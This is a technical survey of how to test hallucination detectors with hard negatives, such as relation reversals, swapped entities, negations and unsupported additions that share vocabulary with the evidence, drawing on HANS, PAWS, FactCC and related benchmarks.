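# Testing hallucination detectors with false claims that closely resemble the evidence

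## What a hallucination detector should measure, and what it can measure instead

Language models sometimes write fluent sentences that are not supported by the documents they were given. These sentences are commonly called hallucinations. They do most harm where readers expect an answer to rest on documents, as in summaries and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Such systems now summarise clinical and legal records, and Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, points out that a single unsupported sentence in an otherwise sound summary can mislead a reader who has no reason to doubt it. A hallucination detector is software that looks for these sentences by scoring how well a given text supports a given statement.

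A detector can do well on a test without measuring whether the evidence supports a claim. It may instead respond to something that usually accompanies support, such as vocabulary or a topic shared with the evidence. One way to check is to test the detector on unsupported claims that share the evidence's vocabulary and topic.

### Grounding and truth

Evidence here means the text supplied to the detector, and a claim is a statement the detector must judge against that text, often one sentence of a model's answer. If the evidence is "Acme acquired Birch in 2019 after Birch lost its largest client," the claim "Acme acquired Birch in 2019" is grounded, because the evidence supports it. The claim "Acme acquired Birch in 2019 for $40 million" is ungrounded, even if Acme did pay that amount, because the evidence gives no price.

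Grounding is a relation between two texts, while truth is a relation between a text and the world. A claim can be correct but have no support in the source, or have full support in a source that is itself wrong, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured how often the first case occurs. They took 500 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist and four more by summarisation systems, and had three annotators mark every word that the article did not support. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word. The journalists presumably knew things that the article left out and did not make them up. A grounding detector should still flag those summaries, because the article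 does not fully support them.

Whether a true but ungrounded statement is a fault depends on what the reader wants. Maynez and colleagues thought such statements acceptable in a summary if they improved it. Bouke takes grounding as the target because a RAG system is supposed to answer from its passages. In the 2020 study, though, 73.1% of summaries from the best of the four systems contained some ungrounded content, and only 7.8% of all its summaries were ungrounded but true.

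Maynez and colleagues also sorted the unsupported content by where it came from. An intrinsic error misuses or contradicts information in the evidence, and an extrinsic error adds information absent from it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates the difference with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic error, while one saying that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic error, because nothing in the article confirms or refutes that claim.

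Papers draw the line between the two differently. The survey uses "intrinsic" only for contradictions, as do Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) in *HalluGuard*. Maynez and colleagues used the word more broadly. They counted it as intrinsic when a system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although the article neither confirmed nor contradicted this. The broader sense is more useful here, because scrambling a relation from the evidence is the same kind of mistake whether or not the evidence contradicts the result. Many benchmarks don't record the type of hallucination and only label each claim as hallucinated or not. Belikova and Rykov object that the results then don't distinguish between a contradiction, an unsupported addition and a swapped name, and that a detector may be good at catching one and very bad at catching another.

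### Five families of detector

The simplest detectors count the words or short phrases that a claim shares with the evidence, as do ROUGE and BLEU, which researchers long used to grade summaries and translations. *Beyond ROUGE* (2025) notes that these scores often failed to capture differences in meaning between factual and hallucinated text, and that pure phrase-counting has mostly lost its prominence.

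Embedding similarity compares vectors instead of words. A neural network turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), which audits clinical summaries, the embedding detector scores each chunk of a summary by its highest cosine (a measure of how closely two vectors align) with any chunk of the source.

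Entailment models are classifiers trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task known as natural language inference (NLI). Trained checkers such as MiniCheck, AlignScore and HalluGuard adapt this idea to checking claims against documents, using training data made for that task.

An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt asking whether the evidence supports the claim. It needs no special training, but it takes a lot of compute to run. The judge used about 47 times as much compute as the signal Bouke tested, which was computed with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

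An internal-state probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. Belikova and Rykov observe that such signals require an open model and often depend on a particular architecture, layer or checkpoint.

Other methods measure how confident the generating model was or how well its repeated answers agree. These measures can be informative, but they do not compare the claim with the evidence. Bouke notes that a model may consistently repeat an unsupported claim.

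### How shared words can stand in for support

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but isn't what the label means. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes how a model that exploits a superficial correlation typically performs well on test data resembling its training data, then fails when the correlation no longer holds. For a hallucination detector, a likely shortcut is vocabulary shared with the source, because people tend to reuse the source's words when writing grounded claims and to add new ones when writing unsupported claims. It is reasonable for a detector to respond to shared vocabulary, since a document always entails a sentence copied whole from it, as Maynez and colleagues remark.

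Lexical overlap makes the idea exact. It is the share of the claim's distinct words that also occur in the evidence:

overlap = (distinct words of the claim that occur in the evidence) ÷ (distinct words of the claim)

We ignore capitals and punctuation at the edges of words, count each word once, and require an exact match, so "firm" and "firm's" are different words. The Acme sentence has ten distinct words: acme, acquired, birch, in, 2019, after, lost, its, largest, client. We compare it with the five claims below.

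| Claim | Kind | Supported? | Words found in the evidence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme acquired Birch in 2019 | copy | yes | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| A takeover followed the departure of one firm's main customer | paraphrase | yes | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Birch acquired Acme in 2019 | reversal | no | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Acme acquired Birch in 2019 for $40 million | addition | no | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Regulators blocked a rival bid | unrelated | no | 0 of 5 | 0 |

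Suppose a test set contained only claims like the copy and the unrelated one. A program that counted words and did nothing else would get a perfect score, with any cut-off between 0 and 1. Now swap in the paraphrase and the reversal. The same program accepts the reversal and rejects the paraphrase, so it gets everything wrong. Nothing about the program has changed, only the company that support and overlap keep in the data. (The paraphrase is an extreme case, of course. Most real paraphrases keep at least the names.)

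The reversal and the addition are hard negatives, which are ungrounded claims built to resemble grounded ones on features a detector might use as a shortcut. A semantic-overlap attack is a test that relies on hard negatives with high word overlap or embedding similarity. The reversal is an example of relation inversion, which keeps the entities and words of the evidence but changes who did what to whom, or whether it happened at all. The addition is an example of unsupported addition, which repeats supported content and attaches a detail that the evidence lacks. Its overlap of 5/8 is moderate only because the claim is short. A claim of thirty distinct words, one of them invented, would have an overlap of 29/30.

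Bergeron and colleagues explain their labels with three sample claims, all set against one sentence about Apple shares reaching a record. By the counting rule above, the grounded claim has an overlap of 14/17, the intrinsic error 7/15 and the extrinsic error 2/17, so a word counter with a cut-off at 0.6 would sort all three correctly. These examples were written to teach a distinction and are not evidence about a whole dataset, but they show how easily overlap can correlate with the label when someone writes a clear case of each.

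*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tests an embedding-based score on two sets of answers. On a synthetic set built from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the hallucinated answers averaged 0.493 and the faithful ones 0.110, and the two distributions did not overlap. On HaluEval, a benchmark whose makers generated hallucinated responses with a language model and then filtered them, the hallucinated answers averaged 0.332 and the faithful ones 0.302, so testing on the synthetic set alone would have made the score look reliable when it was not.

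Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools claims and source documents from earlier datasets. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for each example and analysed about 24,100 of these explanations. Most consisted of finding a passage that matched the claim and quoting or paraphrasing it. Step-by-step checking appeared in no more than about 0.9% of cases in any dataset. The analysis left out the examples on which the model's verdict disagreed with the official label, about a fifth of the benchmark, and these may well have been harder. Matching a passage is a legitimate way to verify a claim, but such examples give little indication of whether a detector could do anything else.

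They then trained a small, one-billion-parameter verifier on the explanations and classified its mistakes. The most frequent mistake on LLM-AggreFact was accepting an unsupported claim because of its wording, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. In the paper's opening illustration, a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck makes the opposite mistake, rejecting the claim that water boils at 100C because the document gives the temperature as 212F. This is another form of the paraphrase problem from the table, since the document supports the claim in different units.

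### Where the method came from

The idea of detecting a shortcut with examples on which it must fail predates the current interest in hallucination. Later tests borrow their form from two 2019 papers, one on entailment and one on paraphrase.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied entailment models, which predict whether a hypothesis (the claim, for a hallucination detector) follows from a premise (the evidence). They suspected that these models rely on three heuristics, each a special case of the one before.

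- The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. It wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails every unbroken run of its words. It goes from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails every complete grammatical unit inside it. It goes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

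The last of these qualifies the remark about copied sentences. A document supports a whole sentence copied from it, but may not support a clause copied without the "if" that introduced it.

The suspicion was reasonable because the models had learned from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by crowd workers, in which far more examples supported each heuristic than contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 supporting and 261 contradicting training examples for lexical overlap, 1,274 and 72 for subsequences, and 1,004 and 58 for constituents. Of the 261 examples that contradicted the lexical overlap heuristic, 133 had a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model could handle those by learning a second crude rule about the word "not" while keeping the first.

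McCoy and colleagues then built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible, because a model could reject a sentence like "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the premise. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that failures could not be explained by unfamiliar verbs.

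"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, SPINN uses a grammatical parse, and BERT is a transformer pretrained on a large body of text. The table below gives their accuracies in per cent. Guessing would score 50 in each HANS column.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, lexical overlap, entailed | HANS, lexical overlap, not entailed | HANS, subsequence, not entailed | HANS, constituent, not entailed |
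|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The entailed cases for the other two heuristics gave similar results to the first, with accuracies between 93% and 100%. McCoy and colleagues reported the two labels separately, which shows that BERT predicts "entailed" almost every time the words match. Averaged over both labels, its accuracy on the lexical overlap examples is about 56%, which would suggest only that the model was struggling.

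Three linguists got 97% of a sample right and crowd workers got 76%, which suggests that the examples are neither too hard nor badly made. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed cases (75%) and non-entailed cases (77%), so word matching doesn't explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that the models behaved consistently with the heuristics, and the detailed results justify that caution. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", which is the same reversal as in the Acme example. But it scored 39% on examples built around "and", such as whether "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" implies that the actor saw the doctor. A model that only counted words would have failed equally on both. BERT evidently made some use of word order, but not when the subject and object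 were simply swapped.

The second paper, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), concerns paraphrase, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. It starts from phrases like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". It reports that only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs in Quora Question Pairs, the standard dataset for the task, have identical words, and that only 20% of those 1,000 are not paraphrases. Training on this data therefore encourages a model to treat sentences with the same words as having the same meaning.

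PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) supplies the missing pairs in two ways. The first is to swap words within a real sentence. A program labels each word with its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation, and uses the sequence of labels as a template. It refills the template by moving the same words to other positions with matching labels, while a language model scores how natural the result is. If the best new sentence scores too far below the original, the program discards it. Only about 3% of the candidate sentences passed these steps.

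Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning, so in a dataset made only by swapping, high word overlap would almost always mean "not a paraphrase", and a model could use that as a new shortcut. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second method, translating sentences into German and back, which changes the wording and order a little and usually preserves the meaning. Of the pairs made this way from Wikipedia, 94.9% were paraphrases. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. The final dataset has 108,463 pairs from Quora and Wikipedia.

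Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the ordinary Quora pairs and tested them, before any retraining, on the PAWS pairs from the same source. The models scored between 83.2% and 90.5% on the ordinary test set and between 29.0% and 38.9% on PAWS. BERT, the best of them on the ordinary pairs, fell from 90.5% to 33.5%. About 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are true paraphrases, so a program that answered "paraphrase" every time would have scored about as well as these models.

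These results come from 2019 models and are not direct evidence about the detectors in use now. HANS can be used to test grounding almost unchanged, because entailment, like grounding, runs in one direction. PAWS is a poorer fit because it tests paraphrase, which requires each sentence to support the other. "Acme acquired Birch in 2019" is grounded in the Acme evidence but is not a paraphrase of it, because it leaves out the lost client. Anyone who turns PAWS pairs into evidence and claims therefore has to recheck the labels, since one sentence may support the other even when the two are not paraphrases.

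## Building claims that reverse or break a relation

A test designer builds a relation inversion by changing one relation in a claim that the evidence supports. The original and edited claims form a minimal pair, which is a grounded and an ungrounded claim that differ by one small edit. The table below applies six edits to claims drawn from the Acme evidence, "Acme acquired Birch in 2019 after Birch lost its largest client". The overlap shown is for the edited claim, and the last column gives the shortcut that would lead a detector to accept it.

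| Edit | Grounded claim | Edited claim | Overlap | Shortcut it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap subject and object | Acme acquired Birch in 2019 | Birch acquired Acme in 2019 | 5/5 | matching words in any order |
| Attach an attribute to the wrong entity | Birch lost its largest client | Acme lost its largest client | 5/5 | checking only that the name and the attribute both appear |
| Insert a negation | Birch lost its largest client | Birch never lost its largest client | 5/6 | giving little weight to small words |
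| Replace the predicate by its opposite | Birch lost its largest client | Birch kept its largest client | 4/5 | treating words on the same topic as equivalent |
| Reverse the order in time | Acme acquired Birch after Birch lost its largest client | Birch lost its largest client after Acme acquired Birch | 8/8 | checking only that both events appear |
| Misdirect a pronoun | Acme acquired Birch after Birch lost its largest client | Acme acquired Birch after losing its largest client | 7/8 | matching phrases without working out whose client "its" means |

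The evidence does not rule out that Acme lost a client too, so the claim with the misplaced attribute is unsupported but not contradicted, which is enough for a test of grounding. Language models also make this mistake on their own. Yamada and Arase (2026) give an example in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, using a passage that compares two American employment laws. In the passage, the Americans with Disabilities Act covers private employers with four to fifteen employees, but the model's answer gave that range to the other law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act.

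Exchanging two names or two numbers requires evidence that contains both. Suppose the Acme evidence continued with "Acme acquired Cedar in 2021". The claims "Acme acquired Birch in 2021" and "Acme acquired Cedar in 2019" would both be ungrounded but have an overlap of 1.0, and a detector that only looked up each name and date would accept them. *CLIFF* (2021), a method that trains summarisation systems partly on deliberately wrong summaries, uses a one-way version of this edit. It replaces a name in the summary with another name of the same type from the article, so that an owl found in Flintshire becomes an owl found in Bettisfield. The replacement is meant to imitate intrinsic errors. In the summaries annotated for that work, over 55% of intrinsic errors involved named entities. *GO FIGURE* (2020) makes the same replacement in two versions. One takes the new name from the article, so the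 name is sure to appear in the evidence, and the other takes it from anywhere in the collection, so it may not.

Negation adds a word or two and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so overlap stays high, whereas a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the difference on a small set of sentences written for the purpose, dividing the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Reversed sentences scored about 0.72 against their originals, and faithful paraphrases scored about 0.06. If people write test claims as they naturally would, the ungrounded claims can easily overlap more with the evidence than the grounded ones.

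Embeddings can show the same pattern. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence about research grants and adds "very well" to "may be available". The two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. This is a single example, but it shows how little a negation can move the vector of a long sentence.

Replacing a predicate with its opposite reverses a claim without adding "not". In one of Frias's examples, an instruction for trial participants who report chest tightness changes from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.96. Smaller changes can matter as much. Frias also weakens "must" to "should", and *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of corrupted scientific answers, changes "a very small chance" of a DNA copying error to "no chance".

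To reverse the order of two events, the designer can swap the clauses around "after" or change "after" to "before", but doing both restores the original meaning. The designer can reverse cause and effect in the same way if the evidence states a cause. The Acme evidence gives only a sequence, so "Acme acquired Birch because Birch lost its largest client" is ungrounded even before it is reversed. Biomedical abstracts are better material. In *BioNLI*, Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022) collected abstracts that end by concluding that one protein or chemical regulates another. One of their rules swaps the two names, so the regulated substance becomes the regulator. Another replaces terms such as "inhibition" and "promotion" with their opposites.

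Misdirected pronouns also occur in real summaries. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) quotes an article about the blues musician B.B. King in which a publicist, Angela Moore, tells reporters that "he was back home resting". In the machine-written summary, Moore is the one at home, "enjoying time with his grandchildren". *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) classes this as a coreference error, alongside errors in the predicate, the entities and the circumstances.

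### Why a swap is harder to catch than a new name

A score that depends only on which words a claim contains, such as lexical overlap, gives the Acme claim and its reversal the same value, so no cut-off can separate them. More training data would not help, because the score ignores word order. A false claim is easier to detect when it contains a name from outside the evidence. For example, "Elm acquired Birch in 2019" has an overlap of 0.8 and the grounded claim has 1.0, so a cut-off of 0.9 separates them.

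Neural detectors take some account of word order, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them. But a similarity-based detector built by Yamada and Arase had a comparable weakness. It hides each word of an answer in turn, tries to match the gap to a word in the evidence, and flags the hidden word if the best match is weak. They tested it on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The RAGTruth labels are "baseless" for extrinsic errors and "conflict" for contradictions, each graded as evident or subtle. The detector found 75.8% of the evident and 82.9% of the subtle baseless text, but only 15.8% of the evident and 18.3% of the subtle conflicts.

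The proposed explanation for the high similarity is that a conflict, almost by definition, has closely related text in the evidence. One answer that the detector missed said a pharmacists' association "urged" laws that, according to the source, it opposed. But not every conflict in RAGTruth is a swap, and this example replaces a word from the source with "urged". The results therefore support the argument about swaps only indirectly.

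### A procedure for swapping two arguments

A program can do most of the work of a subject-object swap, in five steps.

1. Parse the claim. Find the verb with its subject and object, and label each name by type. In "Acme acquired Birch in 2019", Acme is the subject, Birch is the object, both are organisations, and 2019 is a date.
2. Choose two arguments of the same type. Acme and Birch qualify. Exchanging Acme with the date would give "2019 acquired Birch in Acme", which nobody needs evidence to reject.
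3. Exchange the two phrases whole, with their articles and adjectives, and leave everything else in place. The result is "Birch acquired Acme in 2019".
4. Repair the grammar. A singular subject may have become plural, and pronouns change form, so that "she paid him" has to become "he paid her".
5. Check the label. Read the edited claim against all of the evidence, and keep it as a hard negative only if the evidence doesn't support it.

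The repairs in step 4 can take a lot of work. For PAWS, a paraphrase dataset built by swapping words, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to filter out the least natural candidates, then showed annotators each remaining swapped sentence without its original. Of 16,280 sentences made from Quora questions, the annotators accepted 10,699 as they were, corrected 3,626 (mostly for small slips such as "a apple") and rejected 1,955.

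Some claims may also contain nothing that a given rule can change. Bastan and colleagues tried each of their rules on 3,000 conclusions in BioNLI's development set. They could exchange the two main substances in every conclusion, but could replace a term with its opposite in only 623, exchange numbers in 543, and bring in another substance from the same abstract in 20. A test set that includes every edit the rules allow will therefore contain far more of some edits than others, and an average over the whole set will mostly reflect the common ones.

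*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) applies similar rules to the retrieved passages instead of the claims, but many of those passages had no number or listed name to replace. The test software therefore records whether each requested edit was made. The same precaution makes sense when editing claims, since an unedited claim labelled "ungrounded" is mislabelled.

The program can also record where it made the change, which is useful for testing detectors that point to the faulty words. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) does this for individual grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its subject. It randomly swaps two words of the same part of speech, then labels links that also occur in the original sentence "entailed" and new or changed links "non-entailed". These labels are easy to produce, but they are correct only if every changed link is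 wrong.

### FactCC's corruption rules

An early example of this kind of editing is the training data for FactCC, a classifier that checks summaries against news articles. Kryściński and colleagues had no large collection of labelled examples to train it on, so they wrote a program to make them. The program picks a sentence from a CNN or Daily Mail article and treats it as a claim that the article supports. It makes further supported claims by translating the sentence into another language and back. It then applies four rules to the supported claims to produce unsupported ones.

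- Entity swap replaces a person, place or institution with another one from the article.
- Number swap replaces a date or other number with another from the article, so that a $12.6 million lien becomes a $3.45 million lien.
- Pronoun swap replaces a pronoun with another of the same grammatical kind, such as "his" with "your".
- Sentence negation picks an auxiliary verb and adds "not" or "n't", or removes the negation if there already is one. "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted".

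The program also randomly duplicates or deletes words in both supported and unsupported claims to imitate the noise in machine-written text. It produced 1,003,355 examples, of which 50.2% were unsupported.

These rules cover only part of the table at the start of this section. The entity swap replaces one name with another, so it can turn "Acme acquired Birch" into "Cedar acquired Birch" but not into "Birch acquired Acme". None of the rules reverses the order of events or replaces a verb with its opposite. Kryściński and colleagues also examined the trained classifier's mistakes and found that most involved summaries that defied common sense. People notice such errors easily, but the researchers found them hard to express as rules. Because FactCC checks one summary sentence at a time, it left out errors that arise between sentences, such as an inconsistent order of events or a pronoun that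 refers to the wrong person in an earlier sentence.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared the errors these rules produce with those of real summarisation systems. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, most of the systems' errors were intrinsic event errors, often because a system had shortened a sentence or merged two. One summary put two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Nearly all the intrinsic event errors the rules produced were pronoun swaps. The mismatch was different on BBC articles, where 60% of the errors made by BART, the summarisation model examined, were extrinsic.

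Goyal and Durrett conclude that such data do not reflect the errors real systems make, and that a detector trained on the data does poorly on those errors. This is a serious objection to using the rules for training or for estimating how often a detector will fail in practice, but a weaker one to using them in a diagnostic test. Testing whether a detector is sensitive to who acquired whom requires clear cases in which only that has changed, and it matters little how often summarisers produce such cases.

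### Edits that leave the claim supported

Swapping the arguments of a symmetric relation doesn't change the meaning. If Acme's chairman met Birch's, then Birch's met Acme's. The same is true of "merged with", "is married to" and lists joined by "and". Zhang and colleagues found so many reordered lists among their early swaps that they wrote rules to remove 99% of them. Even so, annotators judged that about a third of the swapped Quora questions and 12% of the swapped Wikipedia sentences had kept their meaning. Annotators don't always agree on these cases. Three out of five decided that swapping the centuries changed the meaning of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music.

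The evidence may also support both directions. If a later sentence in the Acme document reports that Birch bought Acme in 2023, "Birch acquired Acme" is grounded, and only the version dated 2019 remains a hard negative. Bastan and colleagues note that the causal relations in their abstracts have a direction but are not necessarily asymmetric, since two substances may each act on the other. Step 5 therefore has to cover all the evidence, not just the sentence the claim came from.

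Two reversals can cancel out. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses this to write negated sentences that remain compatible with the original label, turning "A man is moving on the water" into "A man is not sitting still on the water". A program that both inserted "not" and replaced the verb with its opposite would produce such sentences by accident and mislabel them as ungrounded. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023), which generates contradictions to test models' explanations, replaces only one adjective or adverb at a time so that the contradiction holds. It also inserts negations only into simple sentences built on "is", "are", "has" or "have", where the result is likely to be grammatical.

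Changing the number in a vague quantity may not make a claim false, which is easy to overlook. *In RAG We Trust?* illustrates its number rule by changing "over 13,000 miles" to "over 3,000 miles", which is meant to make the passage false. But any distance over 13,000 miles is also over 3,000, so the second statement follows from the first, even if it is misleading. Also changing "over" to "exactly", or choosing a larger number, would avoid the problem. Approximations such as "about 200" and "some 210" are harder to judge, because there is no fixed point at which one stops supporting the other.

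A replacement can also be another name for the same thing. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), which generates errors in Japanese text, gives the example of two common words for Europe and uses a language model to remove such pairs. Wang and colleagues use an entailment model instead. People still need to check the edits after filtering. In a batch of 400 edits that a language model made for ReFACT, human checkers found only 58% of the negations and 57% of the replacements both plausible and false. Wang and colleagues judged falsity by scientific consensus, not supplied evidence, so the rate for a grounding test could be quite different, but it is unlikely to be close to 100%.

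### Edits that give themselves away

McCoy and colleagues kept absurd sentences out of HANS because a model can reject them without reading the evidence. FactCC's rules sometimes produce such sentences. The entity swap puts people, places and institutions in one group, and in one example it turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Matching names by narrower types would have prevented this mistake. But even a swap of the right grammatical type can give an absurd result, as when the pronoun swap turned a man's estranged wife into "your estranged wife" in the middle of a news report.

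In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found many implausible sentences, such as "The grass is eating the horse", in tests where a model must choose between an image's true caption and an edited one. Two programs with no access to the images, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar, matched or beat the best image models on nine of ten tasks. Because the fault lay in the captions, it would arise just as easily if the evidence were a document.

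Words such as "no" and "not" can also reveal a claim's label. Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of their test because these words appeared in the edited captions and so identified them. A grounding test can include negation if some edits add "not" and others remove it. When the evidence contains negative sentences, test writers can draw grounded claims with "not" from it, then delete the "not" from copies of those claims to make ungrounded ones.

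BioNLI may have a subtler version of the problem. Classifiers trained on its examples scored 97% on false conclusions made by swapping the roles of two substances, but only 55%, barely above chance, on those a language model had written under constraints. The classifiers had seen about 4,000 mechanically swapped sentences in training, so they may have learned to recognise the awkwardness of such sentences rather than to check which substance regulates which. These two explanations cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

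Finally, a fluent and plausible sentence can conflict with facts the model learned in training. A language model can reject "Instagram acquired Facebook" from memory, because Facebook acquired Instagram. Using invented companies, such as Acme and Birch, prevents this, as does using real events too recent or too obscure for the model to have learned.

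## Building claims that add unsupported content to supported content

Unlike most relation inversions, an unsupported addition, which is a kind of extrinsic error, doesn't conflict with any particular sentence in the evidence. Bergeron and colleagues illustrate the difference with ungrounded claims about a report that Apple shares reached record highs, briefly valuing the company at $900 billion, after strong international sales. In one claim, the shares fall sharply and the valuation drops below $600 billion. In another, the record is partly due to demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets. A detector can catch the first claim by comparing it with the words about record highs. To catch the second, it has to search the whole report and find no mention of the iPhone X or emerging markets.

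The second claim is easy to catch because it shares almost no words with the report. A harder version keeps the supported part and adds a short unsupported detail at the end: "Apple shares hit record highs after beating Wall Street forecasts with strong international sales of the iPhone X". Of its 18 words, 15 appear in the report.

Existing benchmarks differ greatly in how often they test for missing information. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted GPT-4o-mini's explanations by type of reasoning and found that noticing missing information played a part in under 1% of cases in one component of LLM-AggreFact and over 70% in another.

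### Five kinds of addition

The evidence for every row of this table except the last is "Acme acquired Birch in 2019 after Birch lost its largest client". For the last row, it is "The drug was safe in mice".

| Kind | Ungrounded claim | What is new | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented specific | Acme acquired Birch in March 2019 | the month | 5/6 |
| Invented cause or motive | Acme acquired Birch in 2019 to win back its largest client | the purpose | 8/11 |
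| Claim wider than the evidence | Birch lost every client | the loss of the other clients | 3/4 |
| Unsupported connection | Acme acquired Birch because Birch lost its largest client | the causal link | 7/8 |
| Dropped qualifier | The drug was safe | safety outside mice | 4/4 |

Invented prices, dates and names are the simplest additions to write and label, because a checker only has to confirm that the evidence doesn't contain them. They are also usually the easiest to detect.

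Added causes and motives are harder to spot if they sound reasonable. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch quote the claim that a star's mass and energy determine its temperature. The document explains how to work out the temperature from the star's spectrum but doesn't mention that relationship. A detector could accept the claim based on general knowledge of physics.

A claim can also go beyond its evidence by listing a supported item with unsupported ones. In another of their examples, the claim attributes the laws of energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium to thermodynamics, but the document covers only energy conservation.

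Dropping a qualifier is unusual because it adds content by deleting words. "Some of the patients recovered" becomes "The patients recovered", and "may help" becomes "helps". A detector that checks for words absent from the evidence will find few or none. The deletion has to make the claim stronger. Removing "in mice" from a finding does this, but removing "in 2019" from "Acme acquired Birch in 2019" leaves a weaker claim that the evidence still supports. A program that deletes modifiers indiscriminately will therefore mislabel many of its examples.

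An unsupported connection joins two supported facts with a link that the writer added. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie in which this link is implied rather than stated. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini list the events in each. They then shuffled the events and had the model write them up as a continuous story in the new order. In the original story of the paper's opening example, Mike's violence comes before his breakup with Amy and her outing with John. The altered story puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence. In the easiest stories, 80–90% of the pairs of events changed order, and in the hardest only 5–15% did. These stories combine a reversal with an addition, because the order is wrong and the implied cause is new.

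Another way to create an unsupported addition is to keep the claim unchanged and remove its support. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) made training data by writing statements that depended on several documents and then removing some of the documents at random. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) pairs two opposite statements, that a finding is present and that it is absent, with sentences that support neither. The same claim can then appear under both labels, so its wording doesn't reveal the label. Some support may remain, so the radiograph study removes supporting sentences from the pool of distractors before drawing from it.

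### How supported sentences hide an unsupported one

Many detectors score an answer sentence by sentence and report the mean. Suppose that nine supported sentences score 0.95 each and one unsupported sentence scores 0.10:

mean = (9 × 0.95 + 0.10) ÷ 10 = 0.865

Five more supported sentences raise the mean without changing the error:

mean = (14 × 0.95 + 0.10) ÷ 15 = 0.893

With *n* sentences, one of them unsupported, the mean is 0.95 − 0.85/*n*, which approaches 0.95 as the answer gets longer. The minimum stays at 0.10. This effect on the mean, called dilution, can rank answers in the wrong order. If an answer had ten supported but heavily paraphrased sentences that scored 0.85 each, its mean would be 0.85, lower than the 0.865 for the ten-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence.

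*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a three-sentence news summary whose last sentence is unsupported. Its method uses an entailment model to compare each summary sentence with every sentence of the article, and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. The three scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the average would be 0.985. When the model processes the whole article and summary at once, it gives the summary 0.91, which makes the error harder to detect than the average does.

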